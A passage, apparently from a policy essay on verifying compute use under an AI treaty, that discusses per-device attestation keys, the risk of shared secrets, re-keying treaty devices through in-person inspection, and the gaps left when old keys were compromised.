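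A stolen key does much less damage if each device has its own. One older form of SGX attestation hid which processor in a group had signed a report, to protect the owner's privacy. A treaty device should instead identify itself in its reports, so that other states can reject those signed with a stolen key without rejecting everyone else's. Separate keys also limit the damage when they are used for encryption. Van Schaik and colleagues examined a blockchain network whose computers all shared one 32-byte secret, so extracting it from a single server exposed the private data of every program on the network. Changing the secret afterwards could not protect data that somebody had already copied.

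A device also cannot safely request a new key by itself, because the old key was its proof of identity and a thief with a copy could make the same request. After the 2025 attacks, Elod raised this problem on Intel's forum in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform* and asked whether a physical audit and locked seals could be part of the answer. Treaty devices would probably need both. Inspectors would visit each device, check its enclosure and install a new key in person, or replace the device. If one team could handle 50 devices a day, ten teams would need 20 working days for 10,000 devices.

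Replacing the keys on every device would not reveal what happened while the old keys were compromised. If the host deleted its original logs and nobody measured its power use or network traffic, other states may never learn how much computing went into a model it finished in that period. They would have to choose between accepting the model anyway, testing what it can do, and demanding that the host stop using it.
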